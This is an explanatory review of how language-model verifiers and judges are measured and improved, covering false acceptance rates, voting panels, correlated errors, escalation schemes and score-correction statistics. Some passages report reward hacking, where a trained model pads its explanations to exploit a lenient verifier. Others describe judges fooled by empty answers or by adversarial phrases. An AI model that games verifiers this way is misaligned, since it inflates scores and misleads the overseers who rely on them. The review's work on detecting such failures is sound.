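These figures describe one system on one set of problems, and the base rate can be much higher elsewhere. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), Aletheia also attempted ten lemmas from mathematicians' current research in February 2026, and most assessors accepted its solutions to six. OpenAI later released 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems, and about half the manuscripts were unverified at release. For its results on ten other open problems, OpenAI supplied computer-checked proofs, which don't rely on a language model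 to judge each step.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

Unlike a fixed test, observing a verifier in use shows how often the work is correct before checking, how a generator changes in response to the verdicts, and how much expert time false acceptances take up. But a generator that learns from a verifier changes both how much of its work is correct and what kinds of errors it makes, so it is hard to tell which differences come from the verifier.

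In the comparison of Qwen verifiers, the two verifiers were soon judging programs from differently trained models. To separate the verifiers' ability from the effects of training, the researchers would have needed both to judge the same programs at several stages. Gupta and Joshi suspect that fixed tests understate how often models find exploitable errors, but they note that nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

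In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these problems by choosing a task where a program can calculate the exact reward. A small model had to explain why a set of security rules allowed or blocked an action, and the program could identify which facts had affected the decision. The researchers trained the same starting model with the exact verifier and with several altered versions of it.

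With the exact verifier, the model's true score rose from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 over two runs. One altered verifier checked whether an explanation included enough relevant facts, but not whether it included irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when only three mattered. That verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. Another altered verifier checked only whether the model named the right decision. This verifier soon accepted every answer, and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. Replacing part of the exact verifier with a language model did no harm.

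Because a program calculated the true reward throughout, the researchers could trace each failure to a known defect. The lenient verifier did harm in all ten repeat runs, although the amount varied. Before training, the researchers had measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it tended to score too high or too low. These measurements, together with a short trial run, predicted which kind of failure would follow. Few real tasks have a program that can calculate the correct reward, so it is unclear how well such predictions would work elsewhere.

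## Experiments on making cheap verifiers stricter

Making a verifier reject more work can lower its false acceptance rate. This improves the verifier only if it raises Youden's J, which means the share of errors caught must rise by more than the share of correct work rejected. Researchers have tried taking votes, rewriting prompts, sending doubtful items to a stronger check, and training dedicated verifiers.

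### Votes and vetoes

Grayzel combined the three cheap verifiers from the proof trial by majority rule, which passes a proof if at least two of them accept it, and by unanimity, which requires all three to accept it. The error counts below are calculated, as before, from the published precision and recall on the 1,000 proofs.

| Rule | Cost of 200 verdicts | Wrong proofs accepted (of 659) | Correct proofs rejected (of 341) | J |
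|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone | $0.70 | 63 (10%) | 64 (19%) | 0.72 |
| Majority of three | $1.73 | 107 (16%) | 30 (9%) | 0.75 |
| All three | $1.73 | 45 (7%) | 76 (22%) | 0.71 |

Requiring a unanimous vote instead of a majority to accept a proof removed 62 false acceptances but added 46 false rejections, and J fell slightly. Most of the strictness came from DeepSeek. Compared with DeepSeek alone, the unanimous panel rejected 18 more wrong proofs and 12 more correct ones, at two and a half times the price. Leaving Gemma-4-31B out of the panel would have changed only one verdict in 1,000.

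The majority vote accepted fewer wrong proofs and rejected fewer correct ones than one of its members, GPT-OSS-120B, which on its own accepted 120 wrong proofs and rejected 38 correct ones. But the majority accepted 44 more wrong proofs than DeepSeek did, because two lenient verifiers can outvote a strict one.

Grayzel predicted that unanimity would agree with the experts most often on the 600 proofs held back from earlier analysis, but it only tied with the other combinations. The trade-off between accepting wrong proofs and rejecting correct ones appeared again on those proofs and on the separate ProofBench collection. On ProofBench, unanimity accepted 2% of the wrong proofs and rejected 41% of the correct ones, while a majority vote accepted 6% and rejected 18%.

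Asking one model several times brings much of the same benefit as requiring several models to agree. When a proof passed only if GPT-OSS-120B accepted it in all three runs, agreement with the experts was 88.8%, compared with 85.1% for an average single run. Checking 200 proofs this way still cost only about a dollar. Requiring all three different models to accept a proof gave an average agreement of 90.2%. Repetition helps because some wrong proofs pass by accident on one run and fail on the next.

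Jain and colleagues combined 14 verifiers, nearly all of them too lenient. A simple majority vote rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback on students' programs. Because these verifiers rarely reject anything, even a few rejections are informative, so the researchers rejected feedback whenever at least four verifiers did. This veto rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. It was also less affected by missing verdicts, which had distorted the majority vote.

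Even so, the veto used 14 calls per item and still let through 69% of the errors. Its J was 0.26, below the 0.37 of Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Gemini rejected far more valid feedback than the veto did, so a user who wanted few false alarms might still prefer the veto. No voting threshold could have caught the roughly one quarter of invalid items that all 14 verifiers accepted.

### Why additional votes add so little

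The argument for voting depends on verifiers making unrelated mistakes. If Grayzel's three verifiers did, all three would accept the same wrong proof with probability 0.096 × 0.182 × 0.278, or about 0.5%. That is 3 of the 659 wrong proofs, but all three actually accepted 45. A majority vote would have accepted 8.5% of the wrong proofs if the mistakes were unrelated, but it accepted 16%. Some of the overlap comes from the mostly correct proofs described earlier.

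Gupta and Joshi's survey cites *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which measured such overlap directly. Kohli gave nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct.

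For each pair of models, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The average, ρ, was 0.39. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information as *k* related ones:

effective votes = *k* / [1 + (*k*−1)·ρ].

For nine models this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 effective votes. Adding models can't raise this above 1/ρ, which is 2.6, unless the new ones are less correlated with the rest. Five of the nine already supplied 90% of the effective votes.

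If the nine models' errors had been unrelated, the panel would have been about 94% accurate, but it reached only 72.0%, while the best single model scored 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points, although picking that model in advance would require labels. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas unrelated errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

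Ambiguous sentences explain only part of this. On the pairs where at least 80% of the human labels agreed, the panel still had only 2.7 effective votes. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Choosing models from different developers did not help much, since the three most correlated model pairs each combined models from different companies. The study covers only classification and preference tasks, so the exact figure may not hold for proofs or long documents.

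Better models can share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, amounted to about 3.5 effective votes. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 92% on average, but together amounted to only 1.4 effective votes. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance.

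Small and frontier models shared few errors with each other, so adding five small judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a majority of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Extra voters have to be reasonably accurate as well as make different errors. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did best.

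A higher number of effective votes also doesn't always mean a more reliable majority. In one controlled test, Hossain and colleagues simulated a weakness that affected only some of the judges. The majority vote became less reliable, but the measured number of effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0. In that test, a rule that gave more weight to support from outside the affected group improved precision by 2 to 5 points. On eight collections of real factual claims, neither this rule nor one that discounted correlated judges was more precise than a plain majority vote.

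### Panels of small models

Panels of very small models are cheap enough that some loss of quality might be acceptable. *AsymmetryZero* (Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) compared two panels of five open models on mostly scientific tasks that AI agents had attempted. One panel used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the other used larger ones such as DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, though other studies class GPT-OSS-120B as cheap. Both panels checked the same work against the same rubric criteria, and a criterion passed if at least three models accepted it.

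The small panel cost $0.0019 per criterion, 97% less than the large panel's $0.064. The two panels reached the same verdict on 76% to 90% of criteria, depending on which model's work they were grading. The small models split three to two on 31% of criteria, compared with 9% for the larger models, and one changed vote would reverse any of these decisions.

One task asked for an explicit calculation in abstract algebra, but the agent only restated the general definition. The criterion required a particular argument that the answer did not contain. All five larger models rejected the answer, but two of the five small ones accepted it, one on the grounds that the definition expressed the required idea.

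Most task scores were the same under both panels, because each score combines several criteria and simple answer matching settled some of them. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's work scored 49.6% with the large panel and 37.3% with the small one, while the other three models' scores differed by less than 3 points. Switching from the large panel to the small one therefore cut Gemini's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 from 15.5 points to 5.9. Looram and colleagues had no human labels, so they could measure how well the small panel reproduced the large panel's results, but not either panel's false acceptance rate.

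### Several prompts for one model

Naik and colleagues kept the model fixed and varied its instructions. Each of their 12 error-finding prompts targets a particular kind of fault. With one, the model tries simple counterexamples to each stated lemma. With another, it repairs the proof and rejects it if any repair was needed. The model tends to fill gaps silently, and this prompt makes it treat those repairs as evidence of an error.

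These prompts were too strict to use alone, rejecting up to 37% of correct proofs, and even the most sceptical one correctly identified only 108 of 140 known errors. The researchers therefore had a coding agent, Claude Code, search for a combination that would also accept correct proofs. The search used GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier on 200 labelled proofs, and the best candidates were then compared on another 400 to choose between them.

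The resulting procedure makes 12 calls for each proof:

1. Five calls use the same general grading prompt, which asks for a mark from 0 to 7 and accepts only a 7.
2. Seven calls use specialised prompts, for instance to check each step in order or to examine how the proof applies known theorems.
3. The proof passes if at least 8 of the 12 calls accept it.

Such a threshold can reduce both kinds of error. In an invented example with independent calls, a wrong proof that has a 50% chance of passing each call has a 19% chance of passing the whole procedure, while a correct proof that has an 85% chance of passing each call has a 98% chance of passing the whole procedure. As with repeated votes, a threshold does not catch errors that the model usually misses. The specialised prompts are meant to draw the model's attention to those errors.

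Compared with the best single prompt for each model, the procedure raised balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 points and self-consistency by up to 15.9 points. False acceptances and false rejections both fell. Models not used in the search also improved. On ProofBench, Qwen3.5-35B rose from 75.5% to 85.2%, higher than the frontier models given a single prompt.

Making 12 calls instead of one raises the cost roughly 12-fold, which greatly reduces a cheap verifier's price advantage over frontier models. At the prices in Grayzel's trial, 12 verdicts from GPT-OSS-120B would cost about 2 cents, compared with 16 cents for one from Claude Opus 4.7 and 3.5 cents for one from Gemini 3.1 Pro at its default setting.

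A single improved prompt reduces false acceptances less. In the legal study by Harvey and LangChain, a checklist prompt lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's false acceptance rate from 10.7% to 9.5%, eliminating about one in nine false acceptances.

### Sending doubtful items to a stronger check

Another approach is to let the cheap verifier decide the clear cases and pay for a better check on the rest. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, work out when this is worthwhile. The cheap verifier gives each item a score *w* between 0 and 1. Suppose for now that the score is calibrated, meaning that *w* is the probability that the item is correct, and that the strong check is always right. In the notation used earlier for losses, and with *c* as the price of the strong check, each item offers three options:

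- Accepting it has an expected loss of (1−*w*)·L_A.
- Rejecting it has an expected loss of *w*·L_R.
- Sending it to the strong check costs *c*.

The best policy picks the cheapest option for each item. When the strong check is cheap enough to be worth using, the system accepts items that score above 1 − *c*/L_A, rejects those below *c*/L_R, and sends the rest to the strong check. If the check costs $0.16 (*c*), an accepted error costs $3.20 (L_A) and a rejected good item costs $1 (L_R), the thresholds are 0.95 and 0.16.

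To save money, a verifier's scores have to be sharp, with most of them near 0 or 1, as well as calibrated. If half the work is correct, a verifier that scores every item 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but every item falls between the thresholds and goes to the strong check. Models such as Qwen3-235B, which stated nearly the same confidence whether they were right or wrong about references, are no use for this.

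Since real scores are rarely calibrated, Kiyani and colleagues also designed a method that adjusts the thresholds as it goes. The user sets a limit for each kind of error, say 15%. Whenever the strong check finds an item wrong, the upper threshold rises by 0.85 of a step if the item scored above it, and falls by 0.15 of a step if the item scored below. These movements balance when 15% of wrong items score above the threshold. The lower threshold moves in a similar way whenever the strong check confirms an item is correct.

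This only works if some accepted items are checked again, because false acceptances would otherwise go undetected. The system therefore also sends a small random share of the clear cases to the strong check, and gives those results extra weight to make up for how few are sampled. The researchers prove that both error rates then stay within the chosen limits, apart from a margin that shrinks as more items come in. The proof holds for a cheap verifier of any quality, though a poor one sends more items to the strong check.

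The method greatly reduced the number of strong checks on small Sudoku puzzles, which a model filled in one digit at a time. With the strong check on every step, the model solved 44.2% of the puzzles and used 5.3 strong checks per puzzle. With both error limits at 1%, it solved 43.1% and used 2.9. With the cheap verifier alone, it solved 33.6%. On the hardest mathematics problems, the cheap verifier's scores were less decisive and the reduction was smaller. Strong checks fell from 2.8 to 2 per problem, and the share of problems solved fell from 63.5% to 60%.

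These guarantees treat the strong check, such as human inspection or running a program, as the standard of correctness. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* shows that a language model used as the second check can cost far more than the first without being significantly more accurate. It tested two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. On 5,003 rubric checks with human labels, three language models from their developers' faster, lower-priced tiers cost 16 to 357 times as much, yet each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

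Such a model seems well suited to the first stage, particularly because its confidence was generally lower when it was wrong, but the errors it makes with high confidence never reach the second stage. The study took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of ratings and looked up the larger models' ratings of the same items. In 96% of cases they gave the same wrong rating, about twice the rate expected if the errors were unrelated. For the Decider the figure was 86.5%. Human raters had also disagreed on many of these items, so some of the errors may reflect debatable labels rather than clear mistakes.

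Having the larger models check these errors again would not have helped, since they would mostly have repeated them. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, passing Jev's doubtful items to one of the larger models beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points. Using more expensive models as the second stage beat the best single judge of either tier by at most 1.7 points. Still, on most of the nine sets, the two-stage arrangement matched the best language model for less than half the cost.

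Disagreement within a panel can also show which items need a second check. In Kohli's main dataset, the nine models disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 pairs, and those 681 contained 251 of the panel's 280 errors. A perfect second check of the disputed pairs would therefore remove 90% of the errors, but it would cover 68% of the dataset and miss the 29 errors on which all nine models agreed.

### Training verifiers and weighting their votes

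Training a small verifier for one kind of task can make it much more accurate at that task. xVerify, a family of small models released in 2025, decides whether a solution's final answer matches a reference answer. Gupta and Joshi report that it classified answers far more accurately than Math-Verify, a common rule-based checker. But when each served as the reward in reinforcement learning, the model trained with xVerify ended up only 0.8 points better than the one trained with Math-Verify.

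Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format, and some later work targets that problem. TinyV adds a 1.5-billion-parameter model that checks only the answers the rules have rejected. It improved the trained models by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. This kind of second check can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it cannot lower the false acceptance rate and may raise it. Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's own false acceptance rate is unreported, and that this is common among trained verifiers.

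Other researchers have trained judges against particular tricks. Some judges accept answers that contain only a single symbol or a stock opening such as "Thought Process:". According to the survey, GPT-4o accepted such empty answers 14.6% of the time on average, and Llama-3-70B accepted them 80.6% of the time. Training a judge on truncated answers labelled as wrong reduced the rate to 0.1%, although nobody has tested that judge as a reward. In another study, training on phrases that had fooled the judge cut false acceptances during reinforcement learning from an average of 655 to 42. A new search still found phrases that fooled the improved judges 9% to 31% of the time.

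Weighting can get more out of verifiers without retraining them. Weaver, also from 2025, estimates how reliable each of many weak verifiers is, then combines their weighted scores to choose among a generator's answers. Later evidence on weighting is mixed. Kohli weighted the nine judges by their measured accuracy, which raised the panel from 72.0% to 72.2%. A classic method that infers each judge's reliability from the votes alone lowered it to 70.7%. Across four datasets, the best stable result closed 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a different method, which models the causes judges have in common and beat majority voting on most benchmarks.

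Knowing a verifier's error rates helps correct an overall score. Jain and colleagues used experts' labels for some generators to estimate how often each verifier accepts valid and invalid feedback. They then used those rates to estimate how much of a new generator's output was valid from the share the verifiers accepted. With labels for five generators, the largest error in this estimate was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the four-vote veto. The correction doesn't show which individual items are wrong, so it helps someone comparing models but not someone who has to act on a single verdict.

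### Which remedies improve on a trade-off

Naik and colleagues' use of 12 calls is the clearest example of a cheap verifier making both fewer false acceptances and fewer false rejections. Applying a strong check to doubtful items can also reduce both kinds of error, if the check is reliable and the cheap verifier gives doubtful scores to the items it gets wrong. Running one model several times and requiring the runs to agree reduces accidental passes but has little effect on errors the model makes every time.

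Requiring Grayzel's verifiers to agree unanimously mainly replaced false acceptances with false rejections. That can be the right choice when accepting an error does serious harm, but a stricter single model achieves nearly the same result for less money. The four-vote veto's gains outweighed its losses, but the panel started out so weak that it remained unfit to screen for errors. Rechecking only rejected items makes a verifier more lenient, so it suits one whose main fault is being too strict.

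Almost all these results depended on labelled data. Naik and colleagues used 600 labelled proofs to find their prompts and threshold, Jain and colleagues needed expert labels to settle on four vetoes, and Grayzel used 200 graded proofs to pick the three models. Kiyani and colleagues needed no labels in advance for their thresholds, but got them during use by running the strong check. A team that copies a threshold of 8 of 12 or 4 of 14 without labels of its own can't be sure that it suits its verifiers. On a panel of strict models, a four-vote veto might reject most of the good work.

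## How to measure a verifier's false acceptance rate

Published error rates rarely come from the same combination of verifier, prompt, generator and task that a user has, so anyone who relies on a verifier needs to test it on their own work. Most of the effort goes into finding enough wrong items and labelling them correctly.

### Running the test

1. Collect errors from the task itself. The best source is a random sample of the generator's real output, graded by people who know the subject. Errors that some other checker flagged are easier to gather, but they leave out the ones that checkers tend to miss.
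2. If real errors are scarce, plant some and report the results for them separately. For each planted error, make a similar edit to a correct item that leaves it correct, so that the verifier can't pass the test by noticing which items somebody has edited.
3. Include correct items, because a verifier that rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero.
4. Fix the model version, reasoning effort, prompt and pass mark, and decide how to count missing verdicts.
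5. Run the verifier at least three times on every item. Turn off caching, which would return the stored first verdict instead of a new one.
6. Report the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate with their counts and intervals, separately for each generator.

The matched edits in step 2 are needed because surface features, such as length, can often predict the labels in a test set. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a simple predictor that saw only such features could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public collections of paired answers. They also edited scientific claims, sometimes changing only the style and sometimes making the claim go beyond its evidence, for example by extending a result from one river basin to all basins. Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. At comparable settings, seven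 judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the harmful ones. Testing only whether verdicts stay stable would have missed the judges' failure to respond to most harmful edits.

Step 4 also requires choosing the prompt on one set of items and measuring its error rates on another. Suppose ten prompts each have a true false acceptance rate of 10% and make mistakes independently. When they are tested on 50 errors, the luckiest prompt will typically accept only two, so its rate will appear to be 4%.

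Repeated runs show how much the verdicts vary by chance, but checking the same 50 errors three times doesn't increase the sample beyond 50. Stable verdicts can also be wrong. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested judges that choose the better of two answers. Qwen3-8B gave the most repeatable verdicts on the MT-Bench questions, yet it changed 19% of them when the two answers swapped places.

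### How many errors are enough

A good generator makes few errors, so a random sample of its work contains few errors to test a verifier on. In Jain and colleagues' study of feedback on student programs, 7.5% of the items were wrong, a rate at which 100 random items contain about eight errors. Experts in that study labeled 873 pieces of feedback from Claude 3 Opus and found only 40 invalid.

The table shows how precisely a test measures the false acceptance rate. The 95% intervals are "exact" ones, calculated directly from the binomial distribution.

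| Errors tested | Errors accepted | 95% interval for the false acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.3% to 53% |
| 50 | 5 | 3% to 22% |
| 200 | 20 | 6% to 15% |
| 500 | 50 | 8% to 13% |

A verifier that accepts none of the errors in a test may still have a false acceptance rate above zero. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of accepting none of *n* errors is (1−*r*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on *r* of about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. A verifier that accepts none of 60 errors could have a rate of about 5%, and to show that its rate is below about 1%, it would have to reject all of 300 errors.

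Comparing two verifiers takes more errors than many tests include. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates *r*₁ and *r*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each verifier needs roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*r*₁(1−*r*₁) + *r*₂(1−*r*₂)] / (*r*₁−*r*₂)²

errors. For rates of 10% and 20% this is 196. Giving both verifiers the same errors can reduce the number. About 80 are enough if the lenient verifier accepts everything the strict one accepts, while there is no saving if their mistakes are unrelated.

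These calculations assume the errors are independent, which they are not if many come from the same problem. Suppose 200 errors come from 20 problems, ten from each, and the verdicts within a problem have a correlation of 0.2. By the formula used earlier for related votes, the test is then only as informative as 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 71, independent errors.

*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) shows how much the number of items matters. Its system checks answers about company accounts by looking up figures in official filings and using a program to test the arithmetic. In 18 tests, it accepted no answer known to be wrong. The 95% interval for its precision was 69% to 100% in a test where it accepted only ten answers, and 99.3% to 100% in one where it accepted 560.

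A verifier's false acceptance rate can be very uncertain even when the interval for its precision is narrow. The 560 accepted answers came from a set of 600 written by GPT-5.5. VeriFin also rejected 37 correct answers, so at most three of the 600 were wrong. Even if it rejected all three, its false acceptance rate could be as high as 63%. When the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B answered the same questions, VeriFin accepted only 35 answers, so its precision was less certain (90% to 100%). But it rejected about 480 wrong answers, so its false acceptance rate on that model's errors is at most about 0.6%.

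### Correcting a score with the measured rates

Someone who knows a verifier's error rates can work back from the raw score, the share of answers it accepts, to the share that is really correct. As shown earlier, if a share *x* of the answers is correct, the verifier accepts

*s* = (1−FRR)·*x* + FAR·(1−*x*).

Subtracting FAR from both sides leaves *s* − FAR = *x*·(1−FRR−FAR), and therefore

*x* = (*s* − FAR) / J.

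This is the Rogan–Gladen estimate, from 1978 research on medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. Its main example is a verifier with a false acceptance rate of 30% and a false rejection rate of 10%, so J is 0.6. If the verifier accepts 60% of a generator's answers, the estimated share of correct answers is (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.6, or 50%, so the raw score was 10 points too high. If it accepts 84%, the estimate is 90%, so the raw score was 6 points too low. The two kinds of error cancel when 75% of the answers are correct, and this verifier's scores are too high below that point and too low above it.

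The corrected score needs an interval that reflects uncertainty about the error rates as well as the number of answers scored. With *n* unlabelled answers, *m*₀ labelled errors and *m*₁ labelled correct items, the variance is approximately

[*s*(1−*s*)/*n* + (1−*x*)²·FAR(1−FAR)/*m*₀ + *x*²·FRR(1−FRR)/*m*₁] / J².

In the first example, with 1,000 unlabelled answers and 100 labelled items of each kind, the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%. Verdicts on unlimited further unlabelled answers would narrow it only to 41% to 59%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labelled items.

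In Lee and colleagues' simulations with this verifier, the corrected intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while intervals based on the raw score almost never did. The team also tested the method on human votes comparing chatbot answers, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes as labels. The correction reduced the bias for all six chatbots, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

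### How many labels a verifier can save

Grading a random sample of a generator's answers by hand to estimate its accuracy can take fewer labels than correcting a verifier's score. Suppose half the generator's answers are correct and we want to estimate its accuracy to within 5 points. Grading by hand takes 384 labels. The Rogan–Gladen estimate with the verifier from the example takes about 640, even if the verifier judges an unlimited number of answers.

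Lee and colleagues derive how accurate the verifier must be to be worth using. If its two error rates are equal and half the answers are correct, both rates must be below about 15%. None of the seven judges they tested on the chatbot votes was accurate enough to beat human grading alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closest. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

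A different method makes better use of the labels. Prediction-powered inference, in its improved form PPI++, starts with the result of human grading and adjusts it:

estimate = share correct among labelled items + λ × (share accepted among unlabelled items − share accepted among labelled items).

Suppose people judge 48% of the labelled items to be correct, while the verifier accepts 58% of those items and 60% of the unlabelled ones. The labelled sample was apparently slightly worse than average, so the method raises the estimate. The best λ for this verifier is about 0.63, which gives an estimate of 49.3%. With a poor verifier, the best λ is close to zero and the method relies almost entirely on human grading.

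Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate in large samples. Their formulas imply that, with unlimited unlabelled answers, PPI++ reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. In the example, ρ² is 0.375, so PPI++ with 240 labels gives the same variance as 384 labels alone.

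*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that this saving is limited. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half, and the savings in the paper's experiments were smaller. The limit matters most when a cheap or older model grades a stronger new one. It does not apply when the verifier is more accurate than the generator, which may be the case if the verifier has a trusted reference answer.

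None of these savings applies to measuring the false acceptance rate itself, since the verifier's own verdict can't show whether that verdict is right.

PPI++ also requires the labelled items to be a random sample of the work being scored, so a test set with extra errors doesn't qualify. The Rogan–Gladen estimate still works with such a set if its errors are typical of the errors in that work, because the estimate uses the verifier's false acceptance and false rejection rates, not the share of correct items in the test set.

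### Reusing the labels for another generator

In principle, a team can also measure a verifier's error rates once and use the Rogan–Gladen estimate to correct its scores for many generators. With enough generators, even 640 labels would take less work than grading each generator's outputs by hand. But this works only if the verifier has the same error rates on every generator's outputs.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting a judge's scores with the same error rates for different models can make a comparison much worse. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. After correction with a single set of error rates for both models, Gemma was 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 49 to 19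 points behind, which excluded its true lead.

The judge's J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The correction divides by J, so when J is low, even a small mismatch in the error rates causes a large error. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead as 14.9 points.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each generator and the difference between the two values, with its interval. An interval that excludes zero is a clear warning against sharing the error rates, but one that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the intervals included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

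The score correction by Jain and colleagues, which uses regression, was more successful. Each of 14 verifiers judged the output of each of 14 generators, which gave 196 pairs, each with a share of outputs accepted. From those shares, the regression estimates the accuracy of each generator and two error rates for each verifier. A penalty keeps the estimates close to the values known from human labels, and it gives the most weight to how often each verifier rejects invalid work.

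Without any labels, the regression's largest error was 15.8 points. With labels for one generator, it did as well as the four-vote veto. With labels for five, it reached 1.2 points, but that figure is less reliable than it looks because experts had labelled only six generators. Each test therefore had only one generator left to predict, and the 1.2 points is an average over these tests. The assumption that error rates are equal across generators held well enough for this set of models, but Fiedler's biology result shows that it can't be taken for granted.

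*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes another approach that includes the judge's error rates in the estimate and can let them differ between kinds of output. Fitting separate rates requires enough labeled outputs of each kind.

### When to test again

Norman and colleagues tested whether 21 judges keep the same ranking across three benchmarks, all of which ask the judge to pick the better of two answers. MT-Bench uses human preferences, JudgeBench uses objective correctness, and RewardBench uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table ranks some of the judges by kappa and gives their list prices in April 2026.

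| Judge | Price per million input tokens | MT-Bench rank | JudgeBench rank | RewardBench rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | $0.15 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | $0.56 | 3 | 13 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $0.90 | 5 | 20 | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 | 15 | 7 | 6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | $1.00 | 17 | 5 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Llama fell 15 places between MT-Bench and JudgeBench (the paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14). Some of the movement in rank means little, because all 21 judges had similar kappas on MT-Bench, from 0.38 to 0.51, so small differences could change the ranking. But Llama's kappa fell from 0.47 on MT-Bench to 0.28 on JudgeBench, while Haiku's rose from 0.44 to 0.65, so someone who chose between them on MT-Bench alone would have picked the worse judge of correctness.

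Kappa measures agreement, so these results don't show how false acceptance rates vary. In the studies described earlier, which measured false acceptance, Haiku 4.5 accepted 48% of unmet legal criteria but only 10% of unsupported claims about web pages.

The verifier also needs a new test when the generator changes, because a stronger generator makes errors that are harder to catch. The test needs errors from the new generator, since the old labelled errors don't include these harder ones.

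Unannounced changes to the service behind a model name are harder to notice, but rerunning the verifier on the same labelled items at regular intervals would reveal them. About 80 labelled errors would usually be enough to detect a change as large as the one in Claude Opus 4.7's false acceptance rate on fabricated references, which went from 25% to 9%.

If the original test used planted errors, the verifier should also be checked on real work once it is in use. One inexpensive way is to grade a random sample of the items it accepts. If a sample of 100 contains no errors, precision is probably at least 97%. This doesn't give the false acceptance rate, but it directly measures the quality of the work people rely on.

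Mislabeled answers can make a verifier's false acceptance rate look much higher than it is. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that collected answers marked wrong by an answer key and found that 16.4% of them were correct. Suppose a verifier has a true false acceptance rate of 10% and accepts 90% of correct answers. With that many bad labels, it would appear to accept 0.836 × 10% + 0.164 × 90%, or about 23%, of the answers labeled wrong. A second expert should review all of the answers labeled wrong that the verifier accepts and some of those it rejects, because checking only the accepted ones can only lower the measured rate.

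### Whether the labels are worth their cost

For small jobs, labelling can cost more than paying for a frontier verifier. Jain and colleagues estimate that labelling the output of five generators took 200 person-hours. It found 330 errors, or one every 36 minutes. At that rate, finding 200 errors takes about 120 hours and costs $6,000 at an assumed wage of $50 an hour. If a frontier verdict costs 16 cents more than a cheap one, as in Grayzel's trial, the same money would upgrade 37,500 verdicts.

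A high price does not guarantee a low false acceptance rate, so a frontier verifier's rate is unknown until someone measures it. A buyer can test several verifiers on the same labelled items, so comparing a cheap model with an expensive one does not double the labelling cost.

Using a frontier model's verdicts as labels would cost much less, but, as in the legal study, the count would exclude errors that both models accept.

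The test can also be smaller when the decision is simple. Sixty errors, some of them planted, are enough to rule out a verifier that accepts half of them. If there are only a few hundred items to check and an accepted error would do serious harm, the experts' time may be better spent checking those items than labeling a test set.
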